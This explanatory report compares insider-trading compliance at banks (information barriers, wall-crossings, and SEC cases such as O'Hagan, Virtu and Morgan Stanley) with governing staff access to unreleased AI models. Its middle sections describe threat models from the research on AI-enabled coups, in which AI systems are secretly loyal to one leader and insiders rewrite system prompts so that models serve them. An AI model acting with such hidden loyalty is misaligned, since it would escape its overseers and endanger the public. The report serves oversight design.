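# Information barriers and insider-trading compliance as precedents for governing internal AI use

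## Insider information at banks and unreleased models at AI developers

Insider-trading compliance is the set of rules and procedures that banks, brokers and trading firms use to keep their staff from profiting from confidential information. A bank that advises on a merger learns of it weeks before the market does, and the same bank often runs a trading desk that could profit greatly from the news. Financial firms have worked on this problem since the 1960s. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar problem, because their staff use new models for weeks or months before anyone outside can, often with fewer restrictions than any customer will have. How many of the financial firms' rules and procedures would work at AI companies is an open question.

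### The duty not to trade on a secret

In law, material nonpublic information (MNPI) is information that is not yet public and that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade. The standard example is a takeover that the buyer has not announced, and another is quarterly earnings before publication. Information must meet both conditions to count as MNPI, so the term excludes important facts that are already public and closely guarded secrets that would not matter to a reasonable investor.

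In the United States, it is legal to have MNPI, which bankers, lawyers and accountants need to do their jobs. It is illegal to trade on it, or pass it to someone who trades, in breach of a duty of trust. Congress has never defined insider trading, and Goldstein notes in *Insider Trading and United States v. O'Hagan* that the courts have had to define it case by case. Her list of the people involved includes Wall Street executives, doctors, lottery directors and print-shop employees. Prosecutors generally charge insider trading as fraud, under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Fraud requires that the trader deceived someone, and the courts have accepted two theories of who is deceived.

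Under the classical theory of insider trading, an insider owes a duty to the shareholders of the corporation whose shares are traded, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials. A drug company's finance chief breaks that duty if she sells her stock the day before the company announces a failed trial.

The misappropriation theory also covers people who owe no duty to the shareholders of the company whose stock they trade. James O'Hagan was a lawyer whose firm worked for a company planning a bid for Pillsbury, the food producer. While the bid was still confidential, he bought Pillsbury stock and call options (contracts that gain value when a share price rises), and he made over $4 million when the news came out, according to Quimbee's *United States v. O'Hagan*. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court reversed the convictions, partly because he owed no duty to Pillsbury,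 according to the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People*. The Supreme Court disagreed in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), where Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion held that he could be liable because he had deceived the source of the information.

Freeman (2007), in *Can Disclosure Set You Free?*, pointed out that a duty owed only to the source has an awkward consequence. A trader who tells the source beforehand what he is about to do appears to have a defense, since he has deceived nobody to whom he owed a duty. The same logic would apply at an AI developer. An engineer who secretly uses the employer's unreleased model for his own ends looks a lot like O'Hagan, but if the chief executive approved that use, neither the engineer nor the chief executive does.

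Prosecution comes after the damage, so financial firms also use four controls of their own. Information barriers are policies, access limits and physical separation that keep material nonpublic information in one part of a firm from reaching another. A restricted list names securities that a firm or its staff may not trade, or may trade only with limits. Pre-clearance requires employees to get approval for individual trades in advance. Surveillance means reviewing trades, messages and access records for misuse.

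### Models that only the developer can use

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development because the system already works and produces value, but only for the organization that built it. Most of the concern is about models that the developer has not yet released to the public. After a release, staff may still have a version of the public model with more capability or fewer filters. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts that as internal use too.

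The dates of internal release and public announcement are available for one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave them in the model's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests. Before letting staff use the model widely, the company spent 24 hours reviewing whether it was likely to damage internal systems, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on April 7. Delaney and colleagues therefore put the period of internal availability at "at least six weeks".

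On April 7, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work. It decided against general release largely because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. So for six weeks, Anthropic's employees had access to early versions of a model that the company then judged too dangerous to sell widely.

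Internal use before launch can last much longer than six weeks. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. The public record for GPT-5 is weaker. Delaney and colleagues could establish only that METR, an outside evaluation group, had access for three weeks before release, and they allow that internal testing may have lasted longer. They think the gap between internal use and release has generally shrunk since GPT-4, but they also expect pressure to lengthen it, because a company may not want its competitors to have a model that speeds up AI research.

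Safety concerns could also lengthen the gap between staff access and public release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies doubted whether some unreleased models were fit to release at all. According to a summary of her report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the internal debate extended to whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies for good, which would make the staff's head start permanent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is right about the risk of misuse by insiders.

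Staff also get models that will do more than the public versions. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add content filters and usage rules. Internally, they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Researchers use these to test how much a model could help someone make a weapon, since they would learn little from a model that refuses to answer. Anthropic ran biological risk tests on a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. It later released another model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant blocks lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. The difference between a public model and a hazardous one can be how its safeguards are configured, and some of the developer's employees control those settings.

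Internal AI systems also have wider permissions than public ones. A public chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers, but in Kwon and Casper's comparison, an internal research system may be able to read proprietary code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Staff may also be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the obvious example of abuse, in which an employee instructs the system always to act in that employee's own interest.

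Stix and colleagues called their comparison of internal and external systems speculative because in 2025 companies had published little about internal use. Since then, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has reported that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily, including extensive use as an autonomous agent (a system that carries out long tasks without a person directing each step), though the model had no permission to manage access controls. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* adds that staff often gave it "greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than they had given earlier models. This is Anthropic's account of its own practices, and other developers' practices may differ.

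Outsiders have few ways to check how AI developers use their unreleased models. A released product generates user complaints, independent research and press coverage whether or not the developer cooperates. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use generates no such signals, and that regulators therefore cannot find out for themselves which systems exist inside a company, what those systems can do or how staff use them.

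### What insiders could do with the access

The most serious worry is that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines this possibility. It attributes part of the danger to AI systems that might be loyal to a single leader, openly or in secret. The part relevant to internal deployment is exclusive access to advanced AI.

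They argue, roughly, that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, who can refuse or talk. In their scenario, AI systems come to surpass the best human experts at weapons development, hacking and political strategy. The systems can also do AI research, which lets the leading developer pull far ahead of its rivals. Its executives, or the government officials who oversee it, could then reserve the newest systems for themselves, citing security or productivity. They would have an enormous workforce with no potential whistleblowers, which they could use to design autonomous weapons, take over military systems that others had already deployed, or find weak points in a constitution.

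Such a plot would need many things to go right. Davidson and his co-authors say the risk depends on AI much more advanced than what existed when they wrote in April 2025. They think the risk is significantly higher if one project leads the field than if several are level, though they do not think competition removes it. Mythos Preview does not fit their scenario, because Anthropic opened it to widespread internal use rather than to a few executives. But its release did combine a period of private use with a large jump in offensive capability, and Anthropic decided for itself who got access.

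This threat also makes it harder to borrow from finance. A bank makes a secret safer by letting fewer people know it. At an AI developer, restricting access to fewer people leaves fewer potential thieves, but also fewer colleagues who might notice what the others are doing. Stix and colleagues consider the problem worst when only company leadership has access, and expect little or no meaningful oversight in that case. For similar reasons, Davidson and his co-authors would spread access to the strongest systems among several independent parties. A barrier that only reduced the number of users could therefore make the large abuse easier, even if it prevented small ones.

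The small abuses are mostly about money. An employee might trade or bet on knowledge about a model, such as its launch date or capabilities, which is close to ordinary insider trading. An employee might also profit from using the model to find software flaws to sell, analyze markets, or build a rival product before anyone else has the means. The employee can do this without taking any facts from the employer, by using the model for work that nobody outside could have got done, and laws about securities and secrets may cover little of this.

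A recent criminal case gives some idea of what misuse of internal access can look like, although it concerned information rather than profit. US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV reported in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, citing a court filing, that he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. These are allegations, and they don't depend on the tool being especially capable. It was useful because it could search the company's internal documents.

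### Five questions for each control

Delaney and colleagues divide insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. An unreleased model supplies the means. Controls like those at banks mainly reduce opportunity, by limiting what an employee can do unobserved, and motive, by giving the employee more to lose from trying. Whether a given control does this, at a bank or an AI developer, depends on the answers to five questions.

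1. **What does it restrict?** Banks restrict trades and the movement of information. A developer would have to decide whether to restrict knowledge of a model, access to it, or particular uses of it by people who already have access.
2. **Whom does it cover?** Junior staff are the easy case. In the scenario that Davidson and his co-authors fear most, the offender may be the chief executive, who can often change the rules.
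3. **What trace does a breach leave?** O'Hagan's purchases went through the securities markets, which keep records that he did not control. A request to an internal model leaves a trace only if the developer logs it, and the log then sits on the developer's own systems.
4. **Who checks from outside?** The SEC could investigate O'Hagan without asking his law firm's permission. An AI developer's internal use has no equally obvious inspector.
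5. **What does a breach cost the offender?** O'Hagan faced a criminal trial. An employee who breaks a company's rules on model use may lose a job, and whether anything worse follows depends on whether the same act also broke a law.

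## Information barriers: from the Merrill Lynch case of 1968 to the SEC's 2012 examinations

### The Douglas Aircraft leak

The information barrier grew out of a leak at Merrill Lynch in June 1966. The brokerage was preparing to sell debentures (a type of corporate bond) for Douglas Aircraft, then a leading maker of airliners, which required it to look closely at the company's finances. Douglas had estimated that it would earn $4 to $4.50 a share in 1966. On June 20, Douglas told the Merrill Lynch vice-president in charge of the offering that it had lost money in May and would roughly break even for the year.

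The SEC's *In the Matters of Investors Management Co., Inc. et al* (1971), a decision against the investment firms that traded on the news, describes the sequence of events. By June 21, the figures had reached Merrill Lynch's senior aerospace analyst, who passed them to two salesmen in the New York office that dealt with institutions. The salesmen told three colleagues, and the five of them began telling funds and investment partnerships. One fund ordered the sale of 6,000 shares within 15 minutes of hearing the news. Over three days, the recipients sold 133,400 shares that they owned and another 21,100 short, which means they borrowed shares to sell and hoped to buy them back for less. The sales came to more than $13.3 million. Douglas stock, which had been trading at about 90, fell to 76 when the company published its figures on June 24 and was down to 30 in October.

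*The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall* (Varn, 1984) recounts that during the same days, Merrill Lynch's retail brokers were still buying Douglas shares for ordinary customers who knew nothing about the losses. Time reported that the SEC's staff charged the firm with tipping 15 of its largest customers while thousands of small investors went without the information.

In its settlement with the SEC on November 25, 1968, Merrill Lynch promised to protect confidential information better and adopted a written policy that separated its underwriting division from the rest of the firm. Underwriters could pass on what a client had told them only to people working directly on that client's offering, whether at Merrill Lynch or at another underwriter. If everyone had followed such a policy in 1966, the news would not have reached the aerospace analyst. The SEC approved of the policy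 but declined to say that it would protect the firm from liability in all circumstances. The SEC preferred that companies promptly publish important changes in their finances, which removes the need to keep them confidential.

Lawyers came to call this arrangement a Chinese Wall, a term that survives in the titles of older documents. It also at least partly addressed a legal problem that had worried securities firms since the early 1960s. A firm had a duty to its corporate clients to keep their information secret and a duty to the public not to trade on it, but it also had to tell its brokerage customers anything important it knew about the stocks it was selling them. Retail brokers who knew about Douglas could not have met all of these duties. Keeping them ignorant avoided the conflict, on the theory that what one department knows should not count as the knowledge of another.

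Uncomfortably, the theory lets a firm's brokers go on recommending a stock that its bankers know to be in trouble. In the 1970s, customers of another brokerage, Shearson, Hammill, sued over this, alleging that its salesmen had kept promoting shares in Tidal Marine, a shipping company, after Shearson's corporate finance department learned of the company's cash-flow problems. Shearson replied that the insider-trading rules forbade it to use the bankers' information to stop the salesmen. The trial court refused to decide the point in Shearson's favor without a trial, and the parties eventually settled. Varn thought a barrier should usually protect the firm, but not when the firm trades for its own account. Its interests then conflict with those of the investors on the other side, and he thought a firm holding inside information should stay out of the market.

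### Sections 15(g) and 204A

For two decades, firms mostly adopted barriers in settlements or on their lawyers' advice. Congress made them compulsory in November 1988, after a run of insider-trading scandals, with the Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act. The act's central provision, now Section 15(g) of the Exchange Act, requires every registered broker or dealer to "establish, maintain, and enforce written policies and procedures ..." to prevent the firm, or anyone associated with it, from misusing material nonpublic information. What counts as reasonable depends on the nature of the firm's business. The act also added Section 204A to the Investment Advisers Act, codified as *Prevention of misuse of nonpublic information*, which puts investment advisers under the same duty in almost the same words.

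The word "enforce" matters because a firm can break this law without anyone trading illegally. *Investment Banking Compliance*, a legal treatise (Sacks and Blau, 2011), gives the example of Chanin Capital, which settled an SEC complaint about inadequate procedures in 2008 even though the SEC had identified no trading violation. If an employee does trade on a secret, the firm may also owe a penalty of up to three times the profit if its failure to maintain its procedures contributed substantially to the offense.

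Congress did not specify what a good barrier contains, and no one else did for some time. SEC staff studied 23 firms for *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures Designed to Segment the Flow* (1990) and found no two systems alike, with oversight ranging from tight central control to little or no review. All the firms separated their departments physically, limited access to sensitive files and used code names for secret projects, but most had no formal training. The staff decided against writing detailed rules and left that to the industry's self-regulatory bodies.

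Clearly defined standards did not exist until June 28, 1991, more than two and a half years after the statute, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) set them out in a joint memo, which the NASD published as a notice to its members. Much of the memo (NASD, 1991) concerns record-keeping, because the SEC's staff had wanted enough documentation to reconstruct what a firm had done.

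### How a barrier works during a merger

Suppose a chemicals company asks its bank for a plan to buy a publicly traded rival. The bankers report the request to the control room, the compliance unit that collects confidential information from across the firm. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020), an outline by compliance specialists for the securities industry, treats bankers as the first line of defense because the control room depends on them to recognize that they have learned something sensitive. Under its list of common triggers, a client's request for a specific proposal is enough to require a report. Some banks have waited until the client formally hired them, by which time the bankers may have known about the plan for a while. Pinedo notes in *Good Walls, Better Compliance* that waiting can delay monitoring.

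The control room decides whether the news is material. If so, it adds the rival's shares to the watch list, so that compliance staff can look for suspicious trades without announcing a ban. The control room records the date and the name of a banker who can explain the entry. Under the 1991 memo, it did not have to write down its reasons if the banker could supply them. By 2012, the SEC's staff wanted firms to document every judgment about materiality, including decisions that a deal was too minor to monitor.

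Next, the bank lists the people working on the deal. Only they can open the deal's files, which carry a code name, and they work on a floor that traders can't enter with their key cards. The barrier consists mostly of these ordinary restrictions on access to rooms and files.

A few days later, the bankers want to know what the bank's own chemicals analyst thinks of the rival's prospects. She works on the public side of the barrier because she publishes recommendations that investors read. The bankers could ask without explaining why, but the NASD memo warns that the form of a question can itself reveal confidential information. An unusually detailed request about one company's pension debts would reveal a lot to her, so the bankers may have to wall-cross her before asking.

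They ask compliance for approval, and many firms have the analyst's supervisor make the approach. The bank then records five things:

- the analyst's name
- her department
- the date
- the company or companies involved
- the person who asked for the crossing

From then on, compliance staff treat her as a temporary member of the investment banking department. She is under the same restrictions as the deal team, and anyone who later investigates a suspicious trade can see when she learned of the merger.

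Some people never go through this procedure because they sit above the wall. An executive who runs both investment banking and trading may need to know about large deals to decide how much of the bank's money to risk on them. Compliance staff need to see information from both sides to do their jobs. Banks can't easily avoid having such people, and the control room could not work without them.

The analyst's restriction ends when the companies announce the merger, since the news is then public. But the bankers may go on advising the buyer for months, and they could learn in that time that its financing is in trouble or that another bidder is about to appear. SEC staff have criticized firms that stopped monitoring at the announcement while their bankers were still working on the deal. If the merger falls through, there may be no announcement at all, and some firms then wait for a set period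 before lifting the restrictions.

### The 2012 examinations

In September 2012, the SEC's staff published its *Staff Summary Report on Examinations of Information Barriers*, which described how 19 broker-dealers ran their barriers. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2012) called it the first comprehensive statement of the SEC's views on information barriers in more than two decades, but the report carries a disclaimer that it gives the views of the staff, not the Commission. SEC examiners reviewed six of the largest firms, while the NYSE and FINRA, the self-regulatory successor to NASD, reviewed the other 13. According to the law firm Proskauer, the examiners assessed each firm's barriers against Section 15(g) and looked at whether the firm had adapted them to new businesses and technology.

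Formal wall-crossings had improved by 2012. The 1990 review had raised concerns about training and records, and the staff generally found that the firms they examined had since addressed these, including by documenting crossings more fully. The staff were now worried mostly about contact that bypassed the formal procedure.

Much of that contact was informal conversation between bankers and traders or salespeople, and nobody wrote it down. Firms considered such conversations too numerous to document, so they told employees not to reveal secrets and relied on them to report their own lapses. If a trader later made a suspiciously good trade, there might be no way to tell whether a banker had revealed something to him.

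Senior managers were another gap. At some firms, executives above the wall received MNPI with no record and no monitoring, and many of them also managed sales and trading. These firms kept careful records on analysts who crossed the wall for a single deal, but possibly none on executives who heard about every deal and could influence the traders. Controls on support staff were also weak at some firms. Some of the IT and operations staff who served the bankers worked in areas without physical barriers, and some firms that reviewed employees' emails left out those of IT and compliance staff.

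The reviews were often too narrow. Some firms gave traders inside information for a legitimate business purpose but never specifically reviewed those traders' trades. Others did not check the accounts of institutional customers or affiliated asset managers, or overlooked confidential information that came from outside investment banking, such as through an employee who sat on another company's board. Some failures were very simple. A few private areas had glass walls. In the online data rooms where bidders read a company's confidential documents, firms had no formal procedure for shutting out investors who had dropped out of a deal, or for closing the room once the deal was done.

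The SEC (2012) also described practices it considered effective. Many firms tracked which employees had opened electronic sources of confidential information, and checked that key cards and network permissions still belonged to people who should have them. Some had widened their trading reviews to loans, warrants and credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults), because someone with confidential information about a company can profit without trading its shares. The examiners also approved of banning remote log-ins, blocking downloads to removable drives, and automatically alerting the control room to new deals.

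These findings describe procedures and don't establish how much information leaked. The staff wrote of "some" or "most" firms, and a gap in a firm's controls might never have led to an improper trade. The lawyers Angstadt and Badash point out that the staff did not regard the weaknesses as necessarily violations of Section 15(g). A firm with excellent records could also have had a leaky barrier, which is why economists have tried to measure leaks from trading data. The study is most useful as evidence of where barriers tend to be weak, even at large firms with decades of practice and a regulator that can inspect their files. According to Financial Planning's *Broker-Dealers' Private Information Not Private Enough*, the staff told firms to keep reassessing their controls and planned to look at the informal practices again in later examinations.

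### Named access groups for an unreleased model

An AI developer could set up much the same arrangement for unreleased models. It would need its own control room, a small unit that keeps a register of them and reports to neither the research team nor the product team. Each entry would give the model's code name, the date and the name of an engineer who can answer questions about it.

The developer would first have to decide when protection begins. Deutsche Bank protected its analysts' "research in process" only once an analyst had definitely decided to publish and had a developed thesis. Before then, Barrack and colleagues recount, analysts shared new ideas with customers while still drafting, and the bank paid $9 million in 2016 to settle this and related failings. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it began protecting a model only when managers picked it for launch, since staff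 might have been using early versions for weeks. It would be safer to begin on the first day anyone can send the model a request. The developer could then remove weak or abandoned versions from the register.

A single list of "people with access" would be too crude, because access to a model comes in several forms. Someone in the press office may know the launch date without ever using the model. An engineer may use it every day without being able to turn off its safeguards. The developer could therefore divide access into groups like these:

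| Group | What its members can do | Who would belong | When membership ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Know the launch date or test results | Press, legal and sales staff | When the information becomes public |
| Users | Send requests to the version with safeguards | Researchers and engineers | At public release of that version |
| Testers | Send requests to a helpful-only version | Staff who test for dangerous capabilities | At the end of a named test |
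| Controllers | Change safeguards, system prompts or permissions | A few engineers | At the end of an assignment |
| Custodians | Copy or move the model's weights, the files that make it run | Infrastructure and security staff | At the end of an assignment |

A case against the brokerage Mizuho suggests that the informed group is necessary even though the public often knows that a developer is working on a new model. Mizuho's corporate clients had publicly announced programs to buy back their own shares, but not the days on which they would buy. Staff on one of Mizuho's New York desks told traders on another about each day's buybacks, and those traders passed the details to other customers. Mizuho paid a $1.25 million penalty in 2018. A model's launch date is a similar secret, because outsiders may know that a launch is coming and still pay well to know when.

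Moving someone into a group would work like a wall-crossing. A manager would request it, the control room would approve it, and the register would list the person's name, team, the date, the model version and the manager who asked. The developer should also record the purpose and an expiry date. Banks don't have to record the reason for a crossing if the employee's department makes it obvious, as it usually does for a chemicals analyst on a chemicals merger. The reason for giving someone access to a general-purpose model would be much less obvious. A person who joins the testers to check whether the model can help with biology could use the same access to write malware, and nobody could tell that she had gone beyond her purpose if it wasn't recorded.

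The warning about revealing questions also applies to internal AI use. If a manager asks a security engineer outside the group to design a test for attacks on one particular operating system, the engineer might guess what the new model has just done, so the manager should add him to the informed group before asking.

Banks have found it hardest to apply the rule that senior and support staff need entries too. The chief executive would appear by name in every group whose access she has, with the same logging as anyone else. Infrastructure engineers who can reach the weights through the servers they maintain would be listed and logged in the same way, even if they never intend to run the model.

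Most of this would naturally end at public release, as merger restrictions end at the announcement. But a merger announcement gives everyone the same fact, whereas a release may give the public a weaker or more restricted version of the model than staff have. After a limited release like that of Mythos Preview, most outsiders still lack access, so the users group should stay in force. The testers group should outlast even a full public release, because the developer will not release the helpful-only version. If the company decides never to release a model, its groups have no end date, so the control room would have to review them at fixed intervals and remove people who no longer need access. Otherwise people would keep their access by default, as with the data rooms that nobody closed.

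### The design against the five questions

The list of groups shows that the barrier restricts something different from what a bank's barrier does. A bank's barrier prevents traders from trading on a merger by keeping them from hearing about it. The bankers inside the barrier do know about the merger, so banks separately ban them from trading. Members of a developer's users group would be in the bankers' position, because they would have the model and the barrier would not control what they asked it to do.

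The 2012 examinations suggest that executives would be the weak point in a barrier's coverage. Any control room would find it awkward to refuse the chief executive, and a developer can't assume that its own would succeed where banks' compliance departments often did not. A barrier that exempted the leadership would also create the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. A barrier between employees does not constrain the company itself. Varn's objection to firms that traded for their own account applies here, since a developer could keep perfect access lists and still use the model to gain an advantage over outsiders.

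A developer could keep better evidence of a breach than a bank can. No bank can record every conversation in a corridor, but a request to a model that runs on the company's servers passes through those servers, so the company can log it with the user's name and the version used. Investigators would then have a record of what each person did with the model, which is more than a wall-crossing entry contains. The logs would not capture gossip about the model's launch date, which can leak as easily as news of a merger. They would also miss any use by a custodian who copied the weights to a private machine and ran the model there.

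Outside checking is much weaker for an AI developer. The examiners who reviewed the 19 broker-dealers' procedures had statutory authority. Sections 15(g) and 204A cover broker-dealers and investment advisers, and an AI developer is ordinarily neither, so those sections would give the SEC no basis for inspecting its access groups. The lists would still help the company's own investigators, and they would give an outside auditor specific records to review if a contract or a new law allowed an audit.

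The penalties also differ. A Wells Fargo broker made $175,000 by trading on a customer's tip that an investment firm was about to buy Burger King. In 2014 Wells Fargo paid $5 million, nearly 30 times the broker's profit, because its compliance department had missed the warning signs. If an engineer at an AI developer lends a colleague her login to an unreleased model, the company may pay nothing for having made this easy, so it has less reason than a bank to spend money on a control room.

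### The cost to research

Banks can tolerate barriers partly because the people outside them rarely need the information inside. A trader can work without knowing about next month's merger. At an AI developer, the people outside the barrier would often be the ones who would find the model most useful. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview heavily. A developer that restricted such a model to a small group would slow its own research and have fewer daily users who might notice the model's faults before the public did.

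The usual test for letting someone behind a barrier is whether they need to know, which Barrack and colleagues concede is "naturally somewhat amorphous". A bank can still decide that someone doesn't need to know about a merger, but nearly every engineer could truthfully say that a general-purpose model that writes code would help with their work. The users group would then grow to include most of the technical staff, and being on the list would reveal almost nothing. If managers kept the group small instead, people would probably borrow each other's accounts or ask friends in the group to run things for them. The developer would then have undocumented contacts like those that examiners found at banks.

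Varn describes a related problem at small securities firms, where one person may do several jobs and an information barrier cannot keep those jobs separate. He suggests that such a firm's only practical option may be to stop trading or recommending any security about which it has inside information. An AI developer with thousands of employees is in a similar position if most of them need the same model.

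The developer can still use barriers where few people need access. Most engineers can do their jobs without a helpful-only version, the power to change safeguards or the weights, so limiting each of these to a few people should slow research fairly little. The developer could also give a small group access for the first few days and admit everyone else once the early tests are complete, which would delay most users by a few days. It is hard to judge how much misuse this would prevent. It would hinder an engineer who wants to design a bioweapon or sell a copy of the model, but would hardly affect one who wants to use the ordinary safeguarded version to analyze stocks or start a rival business. To deter the latter, the developer would have to restrict what employees do with the model, much as a bank forbids its merger bankers to trade in the target's shares.

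## Virtu and Morgan Stanley: barriers that existed on paper

### Janney's unfinished manual

Janney Montgomery Scott, a brokerage in Philadelphia, had written rules to keep its bankers' secrets from its analysts. In 2011 it paid $850,000 because it had not enforced them properly. The SEC did not show that anyone had traded on material nonpublic information, and Section 15(g) did not require it to.

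According to the SEC's 2011 settlement order, *In the Matter of Janney Montgomery Scott LLC*, the compliance lawyer drafting the firm's manual resigned in August 2005 before finishing it. Janney posted the manual for staff a month later, and parts were still incomplete in July 2009. The section on bankers and analysts was complete, however. It allowed a banker to ask for an analyst's views only if someone from legal or compliance was present. The lawyer had read up on the companies before these conversations, but her successor as chaperone did not. He compiled the watch list without taking any steps to learn about the deals on it.

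In January 2006, a junior banker and an analyst discussed two companies' earnings with a chaperone present. The chaperone did not know that Janney was advising one of the companies on a merger, or that the analyst covered both. Four business days later, the analyst recommended the stock of the company Janney was advising to at least three institutional clients, who bought it immediately. The merger became public the next day and the stock rose. The SEC did not find that the analyst had known about the merger, although the timing looks suspicious. Phone records also showed a 14-minute call between the analyst and the bankers, and nobody could remember whether a chaperone had been on the line.

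The heads of investment banking and research sometimes chaperoned meetings, which the manual forbade. One supervisor reviewed brokers' outside accounts without access to the watch list, so he could not recognize an improper trade. The SEC (2011) said such failures created a risk of insider trading. It censured the firm and required it to hire an independent consultant.

### Virtu's shared logins

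Virtu Americas, a much larger broker-dealer, executed orders for big investors and also traded with its own money. Its traders could have profited from knowing what customers were buying and selling, so Virtu told customers that information barriers separated the two businesses.

The SEC (2023) alleged that from January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at Virtu Americas and its affiliates could look up customers' completed trades. Staff could open the database with either of two generic logins, whose usernames and passwords were widely known and often shared. The records included the customer's name, the security, the price, the volume and whether the customer had bought or sold. A trader who saw that a large fund had been buying a stock all day could guess that the fund would buy more the next day, and could buy the stock first.

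Sidley's *US SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023) reports that Virtu allegedly overstated its protections in materials including public presentations, a letter to customers, a press release and answers to customers' questionnaires. The SEC alleged that Virtu in some cases told customers that only employees who needed their data could see it. According to Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025), Virtu identified deficiencies in August 2018 but allegedly did not fix them until April 2019.

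Virtu Financial (2023), the parent company, replied that the wider access was "hypothetical" and that there was no evidence that anyone had misused the data. It said the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business onto a shared database, and that other controls reduced the risk in the meantime. Virtu said it had found the gap itself, told SEC examiners about it during a routine examination in 2019, and supplied more than 30,000 documents over the next three years. Its chief executive blamed the lawsuit on politics, and the company noted that it had publicly criticized the SEC's proposed market rules.

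The lack of evidence of misuse means less than Virtu suggested. Sidley reports that the SEC alleged Virtu did not know which employees were using the database and so could not test for misuse. According to Lee's (2024) courtroom notes from an August 2024 hearing, the SEC's lawyer suggested that Virtu might not know whether anyone had exploited the flaws. If many people share a username, a record of its use doesn't show which of them used it, so it can't establish whether a particular trader misused the data.

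The judge refused to dismiss any part of the case, and the two sides settled the following year. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) gives the terms of the judgment entered on December 2, 2025. Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent injunction against violating Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC, whose leadership had changed since it filed the suit, kept only the charge of inadequate controls and dropped its other claims, including all those against the parent company. National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) points out that the dropped claims included the fraud claims about Virtu's statements, even though the SEC had already defended those claims successfully in court.

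### Morgan Stanley's block trades

A block trade is a private sale of a large number of shares. The owner, often a private equity firm, sells them to a bank, which tries to resell them to investment funds at a slightly higher price. Until it does, the bank bears the risk that the price will fall. Owners usually ask for secrecy because the price may drop if investors learn of the sale beforehand.

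Pawan Passi ran the Morgan Stanley desk that bought these blocks. The SEC (2024) found that from at least June 2018 to August 2021, he and a subordinate told selected investors about upcoming sales. The investors sold the stock short, and if Morgan Stanley bought the block, it sold them shares to close out those positions. The bank therefore had buyers for part of the block before buying it, which let the bank bid higher with less risk.

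The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024) describes one of these trades in detail. At 1:35 p.m. on March 19, 2019, a large shareholder in Invitation Homes emailed Passi to ask for a bid, and thanked him for "protecting the confidentiality of this discussion". In the same minute, Passi called a hedge fund manager in London. That afternoon, the manager bet about $22.2 million against the stock, which closed 1.3% below its price when he began trading. Morgan Stanley then bought 43 million shares at $23.22, eight cents below the closing price, and sold 2.5 million of them to the hedge fund. The bank made about $3.4 million. The bid was good relative to the closing price, but the leak may have lowered that price. If the leak caused the whole decline, which the SEC did not claim, it cost the seller roughly $13 million.

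Morgan Stanley had for years cited its confidentiality as a reason to choose it over rivals, according to Euromoney's *Blocks untackled*. It had told some sellers that one advantage of a private sale over an auction was avoiding leaks. In May 2021, the bank was negotiating to buy shares in Star Bulk Carriers from an investment firm that had insisted on secrecy. Passi told an investment adviser about the planned sale, and the adviser began shorting Star Bulk, a stock it had never traded before. The next day, one of Passi's colleagues proposed emailing the seller about the advantages of a private sale.

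An information barrier could not have stopped Passi from leaking by phone to people outside the bank, because he worked in the part of the bank that was supposed to have the information. He leaked despite yearly training on the confidentiality policy and a requirement that all employees certify each year that they were following the bank's code of conduct. He also did not have to act against the bank's financial interests, since it made more than $138 million on the 28 trades involved.

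The barrier inside the bank failed too. Passi's desk consulted the bank's stock traders about how to price blocks. Bank policy required the desk to wall-cross the traders before any conversation that might involve MNPI. The desk did this for share sales registered with the SEC but typically not for unregistered ones. Without a wall-crossing, the traders remained free to trade the stocks they had discussed, and the bank did not have to put those stocks on its watch list, though it often did. The trading division sold some of the same stocks short while Passi's desk was negotiating to buy them.

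The bank's surveillance system generated alerts about some of this trading, but staff did not review them properly. One alert concerned a short position that traders built on February 16 and 17, 2021, just before a block trade that the bank completed overnight. Staff did not review it until January 2022, when they concluded that trading on MNPI during market hours was "not possible" because the deal had closed after the market did. But Passi's desk had been negotiating with the sellers while the traders were building the position.

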